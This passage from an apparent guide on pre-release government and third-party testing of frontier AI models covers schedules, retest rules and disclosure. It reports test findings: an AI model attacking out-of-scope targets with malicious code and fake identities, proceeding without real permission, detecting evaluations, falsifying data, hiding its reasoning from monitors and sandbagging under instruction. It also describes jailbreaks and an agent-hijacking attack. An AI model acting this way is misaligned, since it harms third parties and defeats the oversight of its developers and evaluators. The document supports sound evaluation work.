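| Retest (5 days) | 27–31 March | 27–31 March, inside the window |
| Trusted-partner stage (14 days) | 1–14 April | 1–14 April |
| Public launch | 15 April | 15 April |
| Days from freeze to launch | 61 | 44 |

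The overlapping version saves 17 days, which the developer can use to train the model longer or launch earlier. Set-up can come before the freeze because accounts, network controls and monitoring don't depend on the final weights. The two sides only have to repeat a brief check of the test environment when the frozen checkpoint arrives. Fixes and the retest fit inside the window if the evaluators report each serious fault as soon as they confirm it, so the developer can repair it while other tests continue.

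The 44-day version also fits the order better. In the 61-day version, government access starts 42 days before the partners get the model, and officials use it for 35 days in total, including the retest. The order provides for up to 30 days. A developer could probably volunteer more time, but the agencies may not have assigned staff for the extra days.

However, the overlap leaves less time to find faults. The developer's fixes and the evaluators' retest take 12 days, so the evaluators must report a fault by day 18 if both are to finish by 31 March. Each day after that delays the launch by a day, so a fault confirmed on day 25 delays it by a week, and one confirmed on day 30 delays it by 12 days. If a fault were equally likely to appear on any day of the window, the average delay would be 2.6 days. The evaluators should therefore start with the tests most likely to lead to long repairs, such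 as attacks on the safeguards.

The parties should count the deadline for reporting a fault from the moment a tester confirms it. A draft bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* would give evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. That may be reasonable for a law, but in this schedule a report three days after the assessment would reach the developer when the partners already had the model.

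Repairs also create a second version of the model. The developer should keep the frozen checkpoint unchanged for the capability tests and apply fixes to a separate copy with its own identifier. This works well when the repair is a better classifier. If the repair requires new training, the evaluators' earlier results may no longer apply, and seven days will probably not be enough.

The example counts calendar days, as the order does for its 30 days. That suits computing time, but developers should plan everything that depends on people in working days. The retest from 27 to 31 March 2027 includes a weekend and Easter Monday, a public holiday in Britain, so UK AISI would have two working days. If it needed five, it would finish on 5 April and the public launch would move to 20 April. Set-up in the 61-day version has the same problem in the US, because 13 February is a Saturday and the following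 Monday is a federal holiday.

The schedule leaves out the designation step, which has no time limit. The developer could ask for a decision on 15 January, 90 days before launch. If it has no decision when set-up begins, it could offer CAISI access under their existing agreement so that testing can start anyway.

### Running another test in parallel

A schedule is as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, which project planners call the critical path. A shorter task that runs alongside that chain doesn't lengthen the schedule.

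Suppose the developer also wants a private firm to test the model for the 20 business days that the EU code considers appropriate. That is 28 calendar days, so a test that starts with the government window on 2 March ends on 29 March, two days before the window closes. The launch is still 44 days after the freeze. If the developer waited for the government to finish before giving the firm access, the launch would come 72 days after the freeze. However, a London firm that took Good Friday and Easter Monday off would finish on 31 March, the last day of the window, and anything it found that week would come too late to fix without delaying the launch.

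The result changes if the government needs less time. For a model that isn't covered, the order's 30-day window and partner stage do not apply, and the longest recorded pre-release government test took about eight days. Eight days of testing, seven of fixes and five of retesting total 20 days. The private test then takes longer than the government process and adds eight days. A developer should work out which test determines its launch date before trying to shorten any test.

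Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, on 9 November 2026. UK AISI, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested that model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Three 20-business-day tests run one after another would have taken 84 calendar days, more time than had passed since version 5.1 launched in September.

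Parallel tests still require work from the developer. Engineers have to answer questions from two teams at the same time, and the teams' combined traffic may exceed a rate limit that was more than enough for one. Both teams may also report the same jailbreak in different words. Having one person at the developer keep a single list of problems prevents two engineers from writing conflicting fixes.

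### One government first, or several at once

If UK AISI also tests the model during the American testing window, the schedule stays at 44 days. If it has to wait until the Americans finish and then takes eight days, the schedule grows to 52 days. If it finds a serious fault on the last of those eight days, the 12 days for fixes and a retest would bring the total to 64.

The one real advantage of testing in sequence is that the second government can test the repaired model and may notice that a repair failed. A retest inside a shared window provides much of the same benefit in less time. When both governments test at once, British testers can also report a fault to the developer while American testers still have access and can look for related problems.

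The developer may not have a free choice, since the White House asked in September for models to be held back from UK AISI. UK AISI helped test Mythos 5.2, which suggests that British access before release had resumed by November. A developer should plan to test with both governments at once, keep a later date ready in case the White House repeats its request, and get an answer from its US contacts about British access before set-up begins. If it waits until the testing window opens, UK AISI may already have assigned its specialists to other work.

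### Fixed windows and rolling access

With a fixed window, the evaluators know when to have their specialists ready, and everyone knows when testing ends. But if the checkpoint is a week late, those specialists may have moved on to another company's model. A developer that wants a fixed window therefore needs a reliable freeze date, which is hard to stick to when its researchers keep finding improvements.

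Under rolling access, evaluators keep their accounts from one checkpoint to the next. They can build tools for the model early and follow up on odd results without waiting for the next launch. Anthropic has gone further and embedded staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The weakness of rolling access is that evaluators don't have to finish their tests, so they may have tested six checkpoints partly and the release candidate hardly at all.

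The best arrangement is probably rolling access until the checkpoint is frozen, followed by a fixed window for testing it. The evaluators would use the first period for set-up and tuning, and the second to produce the results they report. It is unclear whether the government would count the earlier access towards the order's 30 days. The developer could instead provide that access under its CAISI agreement, which has no publicly known limit of this kind, but it should get the agencies to confirm that it can.

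### Allowing for a bad result

The seven days for fixes should cover ordinary faults, such as a jailbreak that an updated classifier can stop. Some findings take much longer to fix because the developer has to retrain the model or build a new safeguard. If there is a 30% chance of a finding that adds 21 days, the average delay is 0.3 × 21, or 6.3 days.

In this example, the launch has a 70% chance of being on time and a 30% chance of being 21 days late. To be at least 80% confident of meeting the public date, the developer has to add all 21 days to the schedule, which makes 65 days from freeze to launch and moves the date from 15 April to 6 May. Adding only the average delay of 6.3 days, or even a full week, would leave the chance of meeting the date at 70%. If the chance of the bad finding were only 15%, the developer could promise 15 April with 85% confidence and no buffer.

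Real delays vary more than this, and 21 days may be too few. The US government's suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 lasted nearly three weeks. But on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", a condition with no date attached. Johnson described this as a six-week delay. However, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* both applied the six weeks to the early training of the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January.

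A planner can't put a condition like that on a calendar, but can ask the safeguards team how long it will likely take to meet, how long it will take if things go badly, and the longest time they consider plausible. These three estimates are more useful than a single average.

The chance of delay also falls as testing continues without a finding. Suppose the 21-day finding is equally likely to appear on any day of the 30. After 15 days without one, half of the original 30% remains, and the chance of delay is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18%. The developer can now be about 82% confident of launching on 15 April without a buffer. Waiting until the middle of March to promise a launch date therefore lets it promise one three weeks earlier. This only works if the tests are running properly and the evaluators report faults as they find them.

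### Announcements, contracts and reserved compute

A developer that announces an exact release date before testing starts puts pressure on itself and on the evaluators. Any serious finding could then embarrass the developer publicly, so staff will be tempted to argue that the finding is less serious than it looks. The developer also has to explain any postponement, as OpenAI found when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

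An early announcement lets customers plan a migration, partners assign engineers, and the company show investors progress, but most of these uses need only a rough date. Before the testing window, the developer could announce a launch in "the second quarter", which covers both 15 April and 6 May, and then give the exact date once the retest is complete. In the example, that leaves two weeks, the length of the partner stage, to prepare the public launch.

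Customer contracts should use the later date. Levi and colleagues warned customers to prepare for delays in public availability, so a clause that makes delivery depend on completed testing shouldn't surprise customers who have read this advice. The contract could also let the developer supply its previous model at a lower price in the meantime. Trusted partners need separate terms because they get the model two weeks earlier, possibly with fewer safeguards. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) advised companies that depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their vendors now, because these subjects will probably appear in future contracts.

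The best date to reserve servers from depends on the average cost of being wrong, whereas a date promised to customers depends on the chance of meeting it. If the developer reserves capacity from 15 April, it pays for an average of 6.3 idle days. If it reserves from 6 May, there is a 70% chance that the model will be ready 21 days before the servers are, which means an average of 14.7 lost days of sales. The earlier reservation is better unless an idle day costs more than 2.3 times as much as a lost day of sales. Idle servers can usually run training jobs or the old model, so reserving from April will often make sense, even if the developer promises customers a May launch.

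### Which changes trigger a retest

Developers keep changing models until launch and afterwards. Without an agreed list of changes that require retesting, each change can lead to an argument, usually in the final week. The public documents on the US process don't include such a list. The list below is a suggestion, based on whether a change could make the evaluators' results wrong.

| Change after testing starts | Retest? | Reason |
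|---|---|---|
| New training of any kind | Yes | It can alter abilities and refusals in subjects the developer did not intend to change |
| More tools, permissions or network access | Yes, for the affected tasks | An agent can take actions that the evaluators never saw |
| Weaker filters, refusals or account checks | Yes, for the safeguards | Attackers may need less effort |
| Longer run time or a larger compute allowance | Yes, for long agent tasks | Agents can solve harder tasks with more computing power |
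| Stricter safeguards | No, but the developer tells the evaluators the same day | Delaying a protection could cause harm, though a faulty update can disable another one |
| New price, name, documentation or screen design | No | The model and its protections stay the same |
| More servers running the same version and settings | No | The change affects how many people the developer can serve, not what the model can do |

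Developers will object that "new training of any kind" is too strict, because a minor correction to the model's formatting would add five days. The two sides can agree on a one-day comparison suite. If the scores stay within an agreed margin, testing continues; otherwise, the full retest begins. The developer has the most to lose from a delay, so it shouldn't decide alone that a change is minor.

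Some changes are hard to classify. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, while stating that the safeguards were as robust. That could well be true, because a more precise classifier blocks fewer harmless requests, but a weaker classifier would also block fewer requests. Only testing with harmful requests can distinguish the two, so a large fall in blocks should trigger a safeguard retest, whatever the developer thinks caused it.

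Speed is another difficult case because its effect depends on how the evaluators limited the agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster. If the evaluators set a token limit, the agent can do the same amount of work in fast mode. If they gave it an hour, it could now do up to two and a half hours' work. Evaluators can avoid this problem by stating their limits in tokens.

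A developer can also raise the risk by giving more people access to an unchanged model. Anthropic has expanded the programmes through which organisations apply for Mythos, and Help Net Security reported that Claude Enterprise customers could use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the cyber programme. In such a case, the evaluators should check what the new users can do through that product and whether someone could use it to reach abilities meant for vetted organisations. They have no reason to repeat the capability tests.

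### Notice periods and named owners

The evaluators need notice in stages. For example, the developer could give them the expected month 60 days before the window, the exact dates 20 working days before, and a final confirmation five working days before. After the freeze, it should report any change to the model or safeguards the same day. In return, the evaluators could tell the developer ten working days ahead who their lead tester is and which subjects they will test, so that it can have the right engineers ready.

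Each date needs one person responsible for it. A release manager can manage the calendar, a training lead the freeze, a security lead the test environment, and a safeguards lead the list of faults. One executive should decide whether the partners get the model. If that executive's bonus depends on the launch date, someone else should be able to stop the release.

The schedule should also name the government officials responsible for each task, though they may change. CAISI lost its director in April 2026, the replacement resigned within months, and by November the head of NIST was acting director, the Associated Press reported. The developer should ask for a deputy on every task and keep approvals in writing, so that a new official doesn't have to negotiate them again. Knowing who can declare the testing window closed is even more important because several agencies share the review under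 the executive order.

Some companies now add fixed waiting periods of their own. Scripps News reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models. This hold can run during the first two weeks of an outside test without delaying the public launch. The company's researchers have to keep using the older model until the hold ends, so whoever manages the schedule should record that date separately.

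### The cost of waiting

Developers worry that a competitor will overtake their model while it waits for release. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into an index of model capability. On that index, the lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A 30-day window is 61% of seven weeks, and the 44 days in the example are 90%.

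This comparison overstates the problem. A model can lose first place to its own developer's next model, which does the company little harm. For example, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a higher score than GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 49 days earlier. If every leading developer waits 30 days, their order also stays the same. The full disadvantage falls on a company that waits while its rivals don't, so developers have a reason to want a common rule.

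Actual intervals between launches are a better guide to planning. By Epoch AI's release dates, the gaps between OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, counting GPT-5.3 Codex, were 98, 28, 56, 28 and 49 days, with a median of 49. The gaps between Anthropic's Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 were 73, 70 and 42 days. The 44-day schedule is longer than three of these eight gaps, and the 65-day schedule with its buffer is longer than five.

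A developer that launches models closer together than the testing window will have two in testing at once. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Fable 5 on 9 June, so with 44 days each, the two schedules would have overlapped for 32 days. This doesn't have to slow the pace of releases, because if every model waits 30 days, every launch moves by 30 days and the gaps between them stay the same. But both the developer and the evaluators need enough people to handle two models at once. If an evaluator can handle only one, a queue will form and the waits will get longer.

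The length of the window matters more as it approaches the time between launches. With the 90-day window in the unsigned draft order, the example would take 104 days, longer than any of the eight gaps between launches. The developer would have to freeze its April model on January 1, and by launch that model might be one or two versions behind what the company's own staff were using.

Waiting also sets a developer back further if development is speeding up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. On that estimate, a 30-day wait now sets Anthropic back by about as much progress as a 60-day wait did then. Amodei called even six weeks "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

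The commercial loss is harder to measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but the company has an interest in describing its caution as expensive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delays. One day's trading is weak evidence, since the essay contained other news, but investors did not obviously treat the delays as a serious loss.

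The developer usually still sells the previous model during the window, so it loses only the extra income the new one would have earned. It may also start earning from the new model during the trusted-partner stage. That stage also benefits the public, because partners can fix their software before attackers get a similar tool. A Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled version 5.1's vulnerability discovery figures in scans of Firefox. Two weeks with such a model could be worth more to a software company than to the developer waiting to launch it.

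### Signs that the schedule is failing

The first sign of a delay often comes before testing starts. If the evaluators don't have working accounts on 2 March, each day of delay reduces the 18 days they have to find faults. The developer should postpone the launch as soon as more than a day or two has been lost. Otherwise its staff will try to make up the time later, when fewer days remain.

Progress during the window is easy to check. On day 9, the evaluators should have completed about half of the priority tests. If they have completed only 30%, they will finish on day 30 at that rate, with no time for repairs. The number of open faults matters too. If the safeguards team closes two faults a day while the evaluators report three, seven days of fixes will not be enough.

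Frequent changes to the version identifier are another bad sign, because they mean the developer hasn't really frozen the model. A question from the evaluators that goes unanswered for more than a working day is also a bad sign. Bad signs can appear outside the testing too, such as a marketing team making a venue booking for 15 April that it can't cancel, or a sales team promising the model to a customer without making the promise conditional on testing.

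When a schedule slips, it is better to move the launch date, or to launch without the feature that caused the problem if the evaluators agree that this removes the risk. Someone will suggest shortening the retest, since it comes last and the developer believes its repairs work, but this saves at most five days and leaves nobody outside the company to confirm that they do. Cutting the partner stage saves more time, but the partner organisations need that time to protect themselves.

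If the evaluators have reported nothing by day 10, the developer should ask how many tests have finished and whether the scores resemble its own. The model may be unusually safe, but UK AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and a broken connection or a badly configured tool also produces no findings. A developer that mistakes a technical fault for good news may announce its launch date just before the real testing starts.

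## Acting on the evaluators' findings and reporting them

When evaluators report a fault, the developer's staff have to confirm it, rate how serious it is, fix it and let the evaluators test the fix. The company's leaders then decide whether to launch. OpenAI and Anthropic described this work with CAISI and UK AISI in September 2025.

### Confirming and rating a finding

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. CAISI had early access but attacked the released version, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI found two security flaws that could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. It first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The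 combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

Anyone rating those two flaws separately would have put both near the bottom of the list. So staff should keep low-rated reports open and check whether each newly reported flaw makes an earlier one worse.

To reproduce a finding, the developer needs the model version, the settings and a full record of the attack. Sharing that record can conflict with UK AISI's wish to keep its test questions private. The evaluators can often avoid this by writing a new example that triggers the same fault.

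Reproduction also shows whether the finding applies to the product people will use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. Experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so the result alone was weak evidence about the public version. They gave Astra the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

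To rate a jailbreak's severity, OpenAI first measures how much prohibited help it unlocks, then how much it weakens the model, because some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but leave the model too impaired to do difficult work. For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI starts with a small set of exploit tasks and runs the full set later. The method is sensible, but it measures harm against OpenAI's own policies. If a policy allows something dangerous, a jailbreak test won't reveal the mistake, so the evaluators should also supply their own severity rating.

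The rating also has to account for the testers' advantages. In 2025, OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the faults UK AISI found would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to discover. Those faults can be given somewhat lower priority but shouldn't be ignored, because an attacker can learn a working method from someone else.

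### Repairing and retesting

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI processed more than a dozen detailed reports this way. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. UK AISI also found settings that let harmful content in or out unchecked. Testers can miss this type of fault if they have only the model and not the whole product.

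By the end, UK AISI considered the repaired safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its safeguards, called Constitutional Classifiers, and patched some of the faults they found. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that attack. When it published its account, Anthropic was still using another jailbreak, which the testers had produced with an automated system, to improve the safeguards. Anthropic gave no repair times. The only repair time in either account is OpenAI's one business day, which would be a poor basis for scheduling a redesign.

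A retest should include the original attack, variations on it, and harmless requests that the fix might wrongly block. SecureBio tested Astra's biological safeguards with both harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. A developer that retested only the harmful requests would have missed this second change, which hinders legitimate researchers.

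### Who makes the launch decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group draws on an internal Safeguards Report to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, while Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gave it to an internal governance body. Companies revise these policies often, so the current versions may differ.

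The voluntary agreements give the evaluators no veto over a release. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that the renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are still memoranda of understanding. A government that wants to stop a release has to use other powers. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* describes a case in which the Trump administration did so.

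The people who decide whether to release a model work for the company that profits from the launch. A developer can reduce this conflict of interest by giving its leaders the findings in the evaluators' own words. If staff summarise them first, "the model attacked targets outside its task in 12% of runs" can easily become "some scope issues in simulation". The leaders should also record their reasons for accepting any remaining risk, so that someone can check them after an incident.

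### Choosing between launch, restriction and delay

| Outcome | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Launch as planned | The fault is minor, or staff can't reproduce it on the release candidate | The developer may have failed to reproduce a real fault |
| Launch with added safeguards | The developer can block the harm without retraining the model, and a retest confirms it | New attacks may get past the added protection |
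| Restricted access | The ability is dangerous in general use but valuable to vetted users | Someone may steal or misuse a vetted account |
| Delay | The fault affects every use, or nobody can confirm the repair | The developer loses sales, and defenders wait longer for the model |

OpenAI combined the second and third outcomes for Astra. It launched the model with stronger safeguards and reserved some cyber abilities for vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak. On tasks that required a working demonstration of a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4% in its standard configuration and 92% in the Daybreak Blue configuration. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, the Daybreak Blue configuration fully completed only 3.5% of requests, so vetted users still did not get everything the model could do.

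Restricting access works best when the danger comes from the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also identified the danger that the model itself might take unauthorised actions. A vetted user can have good intentions and still run an agent that attacks the wrong target. If evaluators find this danger, the developer needs to train the model better, tighten its permissions or delay the release.

### UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

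UK AISI found the second kind of danger. Before Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, UK AISI gave the model difficult cyber challenges in a simulated environment, where other AI models generated the results of Astra's actions. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects outside the task. It wrote malicious code, created fake identities and made useful contributions to gain the developers' trust. Because the environment was simulated, nobody was harmed.

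The instructions made a large difference. When they did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they prohibited it more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). This fits with what UK AISI learned from the July incident in its own cyber tests. According to OpenAI, unclear instructions about internet use may have contributed to that incident. A developer can easily act on this result by writing better default instructions, but customers also write their own, and many will leave something out.

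In a set of runs likely to produce this behaviour, Astra discussed the limits of its task every time and often exceeded them anyway. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

The model also often considered whether its environment was simulated, sometimes for good reasons. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is much less worrying. But UK AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly called real systems simulated before taking unauthorised actions. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when the system card came out.

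OpenAI's own test results were more favourable. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into a decoy system in 59.6% of difficult cases, while Astra never did. Yet UK AISI concluded in a later post that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because Astra may have learned to leave one kind of forbidden target alone without learning to stay within its task everywhere.

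UK AISI also tested how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. When Astra wrote no reasoning, its time horizon on maths problems was 30.9 minutes, meaning it could solve half of the problems that take a person that long. Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with these abilities could more easily hide what it was planning. UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and ran out of time to test Astra as an agent.

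The evaluators found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Customers and testers who rely on those summaries could overlook a dangerous plan, so the developer would need to check whether the launched product has the same fault.

OpenAI launched Astra because its overall alignment tests suggested that the model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation, and it had no plans to offer the setting that turns reasoning off. These are reasonable responses, but the monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. UK AISI had also found that Astra might be able to evade monitoring, so OpenAI's case for launching depended mostly on the model behaving well. UK AISI's attack simulations had given reason to doubt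 that too.

### What a clean result can establish

Four private red-teaming organisations tested Astra's safeguards and, with the access and time they had, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI, which had privileged access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks. It responded with new mitigations and continued to test them.

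Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. On a set of 60 questions about practical steps in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true score is probably between the two, but anyone who saw only the first score would have concluded that Astra was below the threshold.

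A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra, with a fast connection and visible reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings, and in 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence that the model was either aligned or misaligned. Developers and critics therefore can't use such a result to argue for launching the model or delaying it.

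The sample size matters even if the model doesn't recognise the test. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ 20,000, or 0.015%, which could still mean up to 150 failures in a million similar tasks. The estimate also applies only to tasks like the tested ones, and most real users won't explain the harm first.

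Finally, a model could underperform on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing this. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it deceived the government's evaluators. But the absence of suspicious reasoning is now only weak evidence that a low score reflects a model's real ability.

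The essay *GPT-6 Astra*, published on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the model's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. This is hard to test, because a model that behaves well and one that hides its bad behaviour produce the same transcripts. Still, if evaluators tried hard, with good access and a test that had caught earlier models misbehaving, a clean result at least rules out the easiest ways for the model to fail.

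### What system cards and governments disclose

Astra's system card includes UK AISI's main findings, some of them unflattering, along with their limitations. But far more people read launch announcements than system cards, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised OpenAI's announcement for leaving out independent findings that made the model look worse. The card is therefore the better source for readers who want to know what outside testers found.

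OpenAI also changed the card after launch. On 9 September, it added an explanation of how its decoy test related to the model's training, and cautioned that finding no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion. Later that month, it corrected health scores that a faulty configuration had affected. Because system cards can change, anyone quoting one should note the date of the version they used.

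UK AISI publishes some results itself. Its post on Astra's simulated attacks appeared on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. It has also published detailed scores for other named models, including a 73% success rate for Claude Mythos Preview on UK AISI's expert-level security tasks. These results don't always describe what the public can use. Digital Today made this point about GPT-5.5, which completed a 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts under research conditions.

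CAISI has become much less open. On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that the White House was reining in the unit (cited in *CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd's office, 2026). According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the new executive order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but the Associated Press' November story supports its account. UK AISI still published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI in July.

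Even before the pause, the public often had to learn about CAISI's findings from the companies. In September 2025, NIST and UK AISI directed readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts for details. Those posts contain useful admissions, but each company chose which faults to describe.

### Whether to publish the findings

The best argument for secrecy is that a detailed finding can help attackers. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had broken into because some systems might still be vulnerable. Developers may also share more with evaluators if they know a fault won't become public before they can fix it.

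Secrecy is harder to defend when it covers the existence and general outcome of a test. Without those facts, customers can't compare models and researchers can't correct mistakes in the evaluators' methods. In a letter released on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that its research helps American companies build better models and tests, and noted that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones. His argument should appeal to an administration concerned with competition, because a government can hardly promote the strengths of American models while keeping the results private.

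The Cato Institute (2026) favoured specific restrictions over hiding the whole process. For test results, that would mean publishing the model version, dates, subjects, general findings and limitations, and keeping the attack methods private.

In cybersecurity, researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. Evaluators could do the same for ordinary software flaws. The practice suits jailbreaks less well, because a developer may never fix one completely and the same method may work on a competitor's model. For jailbreaks, evaluators should probably publish only a general description of the weakness and the fix.

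### A checklist for outsiders

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that outside assessments disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods and resources used, and the checks on the results. An outsider also needs to know the dates, what changed afterwards and who decided to launch. Here is how these questions apply to the Astra card:

| Question | What OpenAI discloses about Astra | Useful follow-up |
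|---|---|---|
| When did testing take place, and for how long? | Apollo had three days; UK AISI had limited time for its monitoring tests | How many days before 3 September did each test end? |
| Which version did the evaluators test? | Apollo had a near-final version; SecureBio had pre-release, helpful-only and safeguarded versions | What changed between each version and the launched model? |
| What access did they have? | Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not Sol's; red-teamers could see which safeguards had blocked them | Did any evaluator ask for access that OpenAI refused? |
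| What did they find? | UK AISI found simulated attacks outside the task and abilities that could help Astra evade monitors | Do the evaluators' own publications agree? |
| What could they not establish? | UK AISI did not complete its agent-based monitoring tests; Apollo could not draw a firm conclusion about alignment | Did anyone finish this work after launch? |
| What did the developer change? | OpenAI added monitoring, tightened its safeguards and addressed newly found jailbreaks | Which change responded to which finding, and who retested it? |
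| Who decided to launch? | OpenAI's leadership, after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group | Did the group attach any conditions? |

The Astra card is most informative about findings and limitations, the parts a company would have most reason to leave out. The question about changes is the one most worth pressing, because "We strengthened our safeguards" could describe a repair that the evaluators confirmed or already planned work unrelated to their findings.

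## Handling a government request to delay or restrict a launch

The government may seek to limit who can use a model even after the developer has finished outside testing and decided to launch, as happened to two American developers in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued a legally binding order to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. White House officials then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners instead of the public, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary.

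### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber defence programme.

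At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before it gave either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. They were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

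Lutnick did not explain the security concern in his letter, and officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran its own tests of eight other models on the same exploit task, and all eight succeeded, including its small Haiku 4.5. Its 12 June statement had mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities, not the exploit code.

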